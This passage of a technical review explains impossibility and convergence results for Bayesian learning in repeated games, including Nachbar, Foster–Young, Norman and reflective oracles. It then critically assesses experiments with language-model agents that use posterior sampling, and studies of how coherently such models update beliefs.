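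The obvious list fails in the two-site game. Suppose each player is certain that the other chooses A with the same probability in every round, but doesn't know what it is. Best responding to this belief is fictitious play with a prior. The best response is almost always to play one action with certainty, and that action changes with the counts of past actions, so neither player behaves as the other is certain it does. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, compares this to each player being sure that it is the more sophisticated of the two.

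A longer list doesn't help. If both players believe that the other remembers at most $k$ rounds, a best response needs a memory of more than $k$ rounds. Nachbar proves that in a large class of games, no beliefs allow sets of strategies that meet all three of these conditions:

- *Learnability*: if the players use any strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's play.
- *Consistency*: each player's set contains a best response to its belief.
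- *Diversity*: if a set contains a strategy, the opponent's set contains certain simple variations on it, such as the same rule with the actions relabelled.

The proof constructs an "evil twin" for every deterministic rule the defender might follow. The twin is an attacker strategy that follows the same rule and strikes whichever site it leaves open. The diversity condition puts this strategy in the attacker's set. If the attacker uses it, learnability implies that the defender eventually forecasts each strike correctly. The defender would then see that its rule loses at least 2 in every round and that covering the forecast site would lose nothing. The rule is therefore not a best response to any belief that lets the defender learn the twin. The same argument applies to every rule in the set, so consistency fails.

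*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) gives an earlier version of the result. Under a related diversity condition, optimizing players each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. The 2003 paper extends the conflict to players who optimize only approximately and may randomize.

Nachbar's result rules out one explanation of equilibrium, in which cautious players with broad, sensible beliefs reach it by learning alone. If learnability and consistency both hold, the priors must already exclude some strategies that the diversity condition would include, so the players are partly coordinated before the first round. Bayesian players may still converge, and some variants of fictitious play do so in many games despite inconsistent beliefs.

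### Matching pennies with private tastes

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) make the players slightly unsure of each other's payoffs instead of restricting their priors or learning rules.

In matching pennies, the matcher wins when the coins agree, and the other player wins when they differ. If the prize is a dollar, both players know that the only equilibrium is for each to randomize evenly, and each can correctly forecast the other's probabilities. Foster and Young replace the dollar with snacks. The matcher wins an ice cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails, while the other player wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which way the coins differ. The loser buys the prize. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

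Suppose the matcher's opponent has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, most recently showing heads. The matcher forecasts tails and so plays tails for certain. But an opponent who also forecasts well expects this and plays heads, which makes the matcher's forecast wrong. Any other pair of definite choices fails in the same way, because one player would always want to switch. If both players forecast well, at least one must be about to randomize.

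A rational player randomizes only when its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. If the matcher's opponent forecasts heads with probability 0.127, it randomizes only if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

The forecast depends only on the player's initial beliefs and the actions so far, so by any given round it can take only finitely many values. If nature draws the player's tastes from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy this equation for any of those values is zero. The players therefore never randomize, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

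This version of the argument, which builds on work by Jordan, assumes that players care only about the current round. The proof for patient players is longer. Suppose both players have learned to forecast each other's play well over a long stretch of rounds. Their payoffs sum to nearly zero and each can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more than zero. If one were almost certain to show heads in some round, the other would foresee it, win that round, and so expect more than this limit allows. Both must therefore randomize in every round of the stretch, which requires each to be exactly indifferent between showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them. With a player's other payoffs held fixed, this indifference holds for at most one value of the remaining payoff, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling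 that value.

The theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game in which all equilibria use every action, as in the two-site game. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small independent random amount, and each player sees only its own payoffs. For almost every draw, it is certain that at least one player's average squared forecast error doesn't go to zero. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium.

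The result depends on the continuous range of payoffs. In the running example, A's mean loss is either 4 or 1, and each value has positive probability. *Belief Learning* explains that in such a case, a player who learns to forecast eventually does so as well as if it knew the opponent's payoffs, so play can converge to equilibrium. With a continuous range, a player keeps narrowing down the opponent's payoffs but never closely enough to tell which side of the equation they fall on, so the opponent's definite choices continue to look random to it.

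### Norman's reconciliation and the games it excludes

Nachbar's evil twins need not be strategies that an optimizing player would use. Suppose two patrols work for the same port authority. Both earn 2 if patrol 1 covers A and patrol 2 covers B, 1 if they swap sites, and nothing if they go to the same site. If patrol 1 always goes to A, its evil twin also always goes to A, which leaves both patrols with nothing. An optimizing partner who had learned where patrol 1 goes would go to B instead.

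Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore weakens learnability. His condition, *optimizing learnability*, requires players to learn only the paths that optimizing play produces. He proves that this condition leads to approximate equilibrium if each player's strategy also stays close to a best response to that player's beliefs. In one example, two players want to choose the same action, and each considers all strategies with memory up to some known length equally likely. With a long enough memory, they can randomize until their actions first match and then keep matching. Because the mismatches stop, the players avoid the poor decisions that their beliefs would lead to if mismatches went on forever.

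This fails where a player's evil twin is also acting in its own interest, in which case Norman calls it an "evil genius". To identify such games, he compares two numbers for each player $i$ with opponent $j$:

$$\varphi_i = \min_{\alpha_j}\max_{\alpha_i} u_i(\alpha_i,\alpha_j), \qquad \Phi_i^* = \max_{a_i}\;\min_{a_j \in BR_j(a_i)} u_i(a_i,a_j).$$

The payoff $\varphi_i$ is the lowest to which the opponent can hold player $i$ when both may randomize. In a zero-sum game, it is the minimax value. The payoff $\Phi_i^*$ is the highest that player $i$ can get by committing to a single action when the opponent plays a best response and breaks ties against player $i$. A game is an *MM\* game* if $\Phi_i^* < \varphi_i$ for every player.

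In the two-site game with $v=4$, a defender who commits to guarding A loses 2 because the attacker strikes B, and one who commits to guarding B loses 4 because the attacker strikes A. An attacker who commits to either site gains nothing, because the defender guards that site.

| Player | Best definite commitment | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, $v=4$ | −2 | −4/3 |
| Attacker, $v=4$ | 0 | 4/3 |
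| Defender, $v=1$ | −1 | −2/3 |
| Attacker, $v=1$ | 0 | 2/3 |

The two-site game is therefore an MM\* game for either value of $v$. The patrol game is not, because patrol 1 can commit to A and earn 2, while its $\varphi$ is only 2/3.

In MM\* games, Norman proves that the conflict remains under his weaker condition if players are impatient enough. In the earlier example, the attacker always strikes the open site. A defender who had learned to forecast this attacker would expect its current strategy to lose at least 2 per round. But an optimizing defender never expects to lose more than about 4/3 per round on average, because it can always play its minimax strategy. Norman also shows that the conflict remains for patient players if all near-optimal strategies give every action positive probability after every history.

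Norman's reconciliation therefore helps little in adversarial games. Nachbar's condition for his class of games has the same form as MM\*, except that the opponent may reply with any action, not just a best response. In a zero-sum game the two conditions coincide, because the opponent's best response is always the action that harms the player most. Norman's narrower class therefore excludes many coordination games but keeps every zero-sum game in Nachbar's class. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves convergence for language-model agents under the assumption that the game is not MM\*.

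### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to build a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set the opponent uses. Computer programs show why this is difficult. If the defender's program runs the attacker's program to predict its action, and the attacker's program does the same with the defender's, neither program ever finishes.

A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A player can ask whether a given program chooses A with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than $p$, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

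The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to choose A than B, then chooses B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program chooses A exactly half the time, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, consider every strategy that a program with access to one such oracle can follow. This set contains all computable strategies. It also contains a combined strategy that works as a prior, because it gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any given member of the set would give it. Finally, the set contains a best response to this prior.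 To choose between two actions with long-run values $V_1$ and $V_2$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the player describes a program that picks the first action with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + V_1 - V_2\right)$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer identifies the better action. If the two are equally good, the oracle's random answer decides, so the player randomizes exactly when it is indifferent.

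Every player's prior then has a grain of truth about every other player in the set, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players who use this prior eventually play approximately as they would in an equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up randomizing almost evenly, although their decision rule includes no preference for randomizing itself.

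The construction satisfies learnability and consistency, so it must violate some part of Nachbar's diversity condition. It violates the requirement that for every randomizing strategy in the set, the set also contain a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the original plays with at least some fixed probability. Norman's result for MM\* games uses the same requirement, so it doesn't apply either. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs are computable numbers rather than draws from a continuous range, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

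Wyeth and colleagues also treat players who don't know the game, a case first covered in an earlier version of the work, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). These players use posterior sampling because a Bayes-optimal player may stop exploring too early. Each player draws an environment, which includes the game and the other players, from its posterior and plays a best response to it until the next draw. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player might keep its first draw for 7 rounds, the time it takes for the weight of the remaining future to halve. Later draws last longer. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1.

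Unlike the posterior samplers that lost to informed opponents, this learner has hypotheses about the opponent as well as the payoffs. In the game with the unknown $r$, where the opponent always picked 2, it would learn, without ever observing $r$, that picking 1 avoids the loss.

The strategies in this theorem are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right action probabilities, but no one can tell how close the current approximation is. An ordinary computable quantity, by contrast, can be computed to any accuracy the user chooses. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable and others are not, and the convergence theorems don't bound the number of rounds needed. The theorems show that a grain of truth can exist in a very broad set of strategies, but they don't provide an algorithm that a defender could run.

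All the players must also consult the same oracle. Several reflective oracles can exist, and they may break ties and fill in missing probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real players, but speculate that it might suit members of the same culture or parts of a single mind. An attacker and a defender have much less reason to share an oracle, so choosing one still requires some of the prior coordination that Nachbar identified.

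### Settling for less

The impossibility results apply to players who must optimize exactly or almost exactly and must also forecast each other's probabilities in each round. Relaxing either requirement makes learning much easier.

A soft-max player optimizes only approximately. In matching pennies, if heads becomes worth 0.001 more than tails, an exact optimizer switches from randomizing to always showing heads. A soft-max player with a temperature of 0.1 goes from 50% heads to 50.25%, so an opponent who still forecasts 50% is almost right. Smoothed fictitious play avoids the impossibility results in this way and converges to approximate equilibrium in zero-sum games. Norman notes that its players' beliefs are still inconsistent, because each treats the other's probabilities as fixed.

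Players can also learn without keeping a single prior for the whole game. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about its opponent, frequently tests it against recent actions, and replaces it if it fails. Each player's strategy is only approximately a best reply to its current hypothesis.

In ordinary fictitious play, only the long-run frequencies approach equilibrium, and Foster and Young point out that this can happen without the players learning to forecast each other. In matching pennies, for example, the players might choose heads about half the time overall but still follow obvious cycles.

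Even approximate convergence can fail outside zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell studied learning rules with bounded memory in which a player's behaviour doesn't depend directly on the opponent's payoffs. For any such rule, they found games in which play fails to converge to equilibrium. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs may be limited to such rules.

A defender can achieve low regret without forecasting the attacker's strikes. Suppose $v$ is 4 and the attacker strikes A in a fraction $q$ of rounds, for whatever reason. Always guarding A would have lost an average of $2(1-q)$ per round, and always guarding B would have lost $4q$. The smaller of these losses is at most 4/3, which it reaches when $q$ is 1/3. So if the defender's average regret against the best single action in hindsight goes to zero, its long-run average loss can't exceed 4/3, the minimax value.

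## Language-model agents that sample opponents and payoffs

Kalai and Lehrer's players best respond to their whole belief about the opponent, which is a lot to expect of an agent that chooses its actions with a language model. Kang replaces this requirement with a simpler rule and extends the rule to players who don't know their own payoffs. Kang aims to show that separately built agents that use ordinary language models, such as those that shop or set prices for different owners, can reach equilibrium in repeated games without special training.

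### One draw for the opponent and one for the payoffs

In Kang's model, every player sees all the actions but only its own noisy payoffs. A player knows the noise distribution but not its own mean payoff for each combination of actions. It starts with a finite list of strategies the opponent may be using and a finite list of *payoff matrices*, each giving a possible mean payoff for every combination. It doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs because it forecasts the opponent's actions directly.

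Let $m(a)$ be the mean payoff that matrix $m$ gives for the joint action $a$, and let $\psi(r;\mu)$ be the probability density of receiving $r$ when the mean is $\mu$. After joint actions $a^1,\dots,a^{t-1}$ and payoffs $r^1,\dots,r^{t-1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_t(m) \;\propto\; \pi_0(m)\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\psi\big(r^s;\,m(a^s)\big).$$

The player keeps a separate posterior over the opponent's strategies, based on the actions alone. In *posterior-sampling best response*, it then does the following:

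1. It draws one opponent strategy from the first list according to its posterior.
2. It draws one payoff matrix from the second list in the same way.
3. It plays the plan for the rest of the game that would be best if both draws were correct.

Wyeth and colleagues' players also draw the game and the opponent from a posterior, but it covers too many hypotheses for any real program to handle, unlike Kang's lists, which are short enough to use.

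Sampling a payoff matrix solves the earlier problem in which the attacker splits its strikes evenly and the defender always guards A. While the defender's belief is at even odds, it draws $v=1$ half the time and then guards B, so it sees an unguarded strike on A in about a quarter of rounds. It doesn't calculate whether this information is worth the loss.

### The loss from sampling

A plan based on one draw may be worse than the best plan for the whole belief. Kang bounds the difference. Let $\alpha$ be the posterior probability of opponent strategies that would give some plan the wrong value, and $\delta$ the posterior probability of payoff matrices that would do so. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sampled plan falls short of the best one by at most

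$$2\alpha + 4\delta.$$

Both plans are valued with the true payoffs and the player's current forecast of the opponent.

For the proof, let $r=(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$ be the probability that both draws are correct, and let $M$ be the best value achievable against the true opponent with the true payoffs. Under its own beliefs, the sampler expects at least $r^2M$, because it draws correctly with probability $r$ and its beliefs give the correct hypotheses weight $r$. No plan can be worth more than $rM+(1-r)$ under those beliefs, so the sampler's plan falls short of the best one by at most $2(1-r)\le 2\alpha+2\delta$. Replacing the believed payoffs with the true ones can change the value of each of these two plans by up to $\delta$, which adds the remaining $2\delta$.

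The bound is very loose until the player is nearly certain. Suppose $v$ is 1 and the attacker splits its strikes evenly. The defender gives probability 0.2 to $v=4$ and 0.1 to an attacker who strikes A only 20% of the time. It guards A only if it draws both $v=4$ and the even attacker, which happens with probability 0.18. These draws add an average of 0.11 to its loss per round, or less than 3% of the range of mean losses. The bound is $2(0.1)+4(0.2)=1$, the entire range.

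### The convergence theorem and its conditions

If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both go to zero, the sampled plans become approximately optimal. Kang combines this with Kalai and Lehrer's result on accurate forecasts and reaches the same conclusion as they did, that play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. For players who use the sampling rule, this depends on several conditions:

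- Each player's lists contain the opponent's actual strategy and the player's own true payoff matrix, both with positive prior probability.
- As play continues, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ go to zero. The theorem assumes this rather than proving it.
- Players carry out the plans they select. In the experiments, they draw again every round.
- The game is not an MM\* game.

The last condition excludes the two-site game. The sampling rule shows why adversarial games are difficult. The defender's choices vary mainly because its draws do, and its draws vary only while it is uncertain. As $\alpha$ and $\delta$ shrink, the defender settles on a best response to one hypothesis, which is usually a single action that an attacker can predict. But minimax play requires the defender to keep randomizing even when it knows everything about the game.

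The first condition is also hard to meet when both players use the rule. The opponent's strategy is then to sample and plan using payoffs that the other player never sees, and a list of simple strategies won't include that. Kang checks the conditions on the opponent lists for a different case, in which the opponent follows a fixed target strategy from the first round. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the list contains one strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, plus seven constant or repeating patterns that each predict a defection by round four. Kang leaves out unconditional cooperation because it would look the same as the target for as long as both players cooperated, even though the best response to it is to defect. The check doesn't cover the lists used in the experiments, which may be longer.

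The condition on $\delta$ has a similar problem. Once two players settle into mutual cooperation, they no longer see what a lone defector earns, so their beliefs about that payoff stop changing while wrong values still have some probability. Kang suggests that errors about payoffs off the path of play do no harm, but the formal definition counts a matrix as wrong if it misvalues any plan, including a plan to defect. So $\delta$ can't go to zero while both players keep cooperating. The rule may still work where the theorem doesn't apply, because if one of the remaining values made defection look best, the player would sooner or later draw it, defect and learn the payoff.

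### Five repeated games

Kang tested the rule with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, playing against a copy of itself. There were five games:

- In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to match but prefer different options.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns 3 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner loses 5.
- In the promotion game, two firms can take turns offering discounts.
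- In the Samaritan game, a helper supports a recipient who may work or shirk.
- In the lemons game, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy.

Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and the game then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang compared the sampling rule with two simpler methods. In the direct method, the model chose an action with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the predict-first method, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own. The score was the percentage of rounds 190 to 200 in which both players' actions matched a target, averaged over 20 runs.

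In the main test, the target was a specific cooperative path, such as permanent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt described the cooperative strategy and included an instruction to "strongly expect" the opponent to follow it. With known payoffs, both simpler methods scored 0% in every game. The table shows the other results.

| Game | Sampling, known payoffs | Sampling, unknown payoffs | Predict-first, unknown payoffs | Direct, unknown payoffs |
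|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Promotion | 100.0% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Samaritan | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Lemons | 100.0% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

A looser test also accepted equilibrium actions of the one-round game, such as mutual defection. With known payoffs, all three methods scored 100% in every game, except that the direct method scored 0% in the lemons game. With unknown payoffs, sampling scored between 90.5% and 100%, the predict-first method between 60% and 100%, and the direct method between 69.1% and 100%.

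The predict-first method fails on the cooperative path mostly because of its design. A player who expects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and considers only the current round will defect, because defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. In four of the five games, at least one player can gain immediately by leaving the path. In the fifth, Battle of the Sexes, every action on the target path is already the best response to the other player's action, so short-sightedness can't explain the scores of 0%.

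When payoffs were unknown, each player considered nine possible values for each mean payoff, centred on the true value and spaced half a standard deviation of the noise apart. If the prior was uniform, its mean would therefore have been correct. Even so, it takes about 55 observations of a joint action for the odds of the true value against its nearest neighbour to grow a thousandfold, and many joint actions are played far fewer times. This probably explains part of the drop from nearly 100% to between 73% and 79%.

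### What the language model contributes

In Kang's experiments, ordinary code outside the language model computes the payoff posterior, using a normal distribution for the noise, and draws the payoff matrix from it. The code also simulates each candidate plan against the sampled opponent strategy and chooses the action. At most, the model reads the history and names one opponent strategy from the list, and the software has a setting that does even this step without the model.

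The sampling agent had a planning program that the other two agents lacked. The prompt also named the strategy the opponent was expected to follow. With known payoffs, a program that copied this name without calling the model would presumably have cooperated as well. The paper attributes the results to the reasoning abilities of modern AI agents, but the experiments don't separate the effect of those abilities from that of the planner. A fairer comparison would give all three methods the same planner or have the model do its own planning.

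It is also unclear whether the model's choice of strategy is a draw from a posterior. The prompt includes an instruction to give recent rounds more weight because the opponent may have changed strategy, but Bayes' rule weights all rounds equally when the opponent's strategy is assumed to be fixed.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, found that language-model agents explored poorly on their own, so they built posterior sampling out of three separate model calls. The first call summarizes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, the second draws a plausible hypothesis from the summary, and the third acts as if that hypothesis were true. Kang, however, cites the paper as arguing that language models naturally carry out posterior sampling.

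Their results suggest that a model's draws can be too narrow. In one task, the agent chose among five options. One paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model often favoured the option with the most successes so far. Raising the temperature to 1.2 made it explore more, and its regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. The right temperature may differ from one task to another.

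The results also depended on the model. In a small river-navigation task with random currents, the method failed with GPT-4o but matched standard posterior sampling with o1-mini. Planning errors returned when the river was longer. Both models are now more than two years old, and none of the tasks had an adaptive opponent.

Arumugam and Griffiths also tested a sampling agent on customers' technical problems. The agent started from a list of possible causes that the model had written. This list sometimes omitted the true cause, and the agent then had no way to recover. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without identifying it, the agent did far better than the other methods. Kang's experiments don't test how an agent performs when the truth is missing, because their lists always contain the true payoffs.

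### How coherently language models update their beliefs

If a language model does the updating itself, its beliefs should change roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between models' changes in belief and the changes Bayes' rule predicts. It inferred beliefs from the probabilities a model assigns to possible output text, not from a number the model states. Across five families of models that had only been pretrained, larger and more capable models were more consistent with Bayes' rule.

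*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied a similar measure to games and found that models' beliefs became less consistent as play went on, whether the models stated those beliefs or researchers inferred them from the models' internal activity. This decline is a problem for long-run theorems that assume correct updating, since a Bayesian player's forecasts should improve with more rounds.

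Another test checks whether a model's beliefs drift in a particular direction as it conditions on data it generated itself. A Bayesian's beliefs should not, because they are a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Falck and colleagues that language models violate this property in simple statistical tasks. But Kang cites the same work among the evidence that language models learn in a Bayesian way.

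Language models seem to do better when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models chose experiments to identify a hidden answer, including in the game Twenty Questions. Without reasoning, their beliefs soon moved far from the correct posterior, and final success rates were at least 30% lower than with exact updating. Reasoning made the gap much smaller. The direct method in Kang's experiments had reasoning switched off, so its scores may understate what the same model could do with reasoning on.

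### Whether models act on what they believe

A model might update correctly and still choose actions that don't follow from its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and then, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about whether the patient has the condition, its decision should provide no further information about that.

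All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities. The gap was often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, and the results were borderline in the other six.

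Kang uses an earlier version of this work to argue that language models are posterior samplers rather than maximizers of expected payoff. The tests don't distinguish between the two, because they also allow for soft-max players. They do show that a model's stated belief can leave out something that affects its decision. A defender who asked a model to forecast the next strike and gave the number to a planner could lose that information.

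More capable models may have more unified beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models about the same uncertain facts through 16 different prompts, some requesting probabilities and others decisions. For the most capable models, the answers to all 16 could be accurately reconstructed from a single number representing the underlying belief. Their stated probabilities were also relatively good measures of that belief.

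Agreement across separate questions doesn't guarantee that beliefs guide a long series of actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed models as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds. The models' preferences sharpened and their reported uncertainty fell around the point where they committed to a move. But individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the preferred move.

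*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) proposes leaving the language model unchanged and putting the Bayesian reasoning in the software that decides when to call it and how to use its answers. Kang's code already handles payoffs this way. In the two-site game, such software could compute the exact updated odds on $v$ after every unguarded strike on A. It would still need a list of possible attackers, and correct updating would not help if the real attacker were not on the list.
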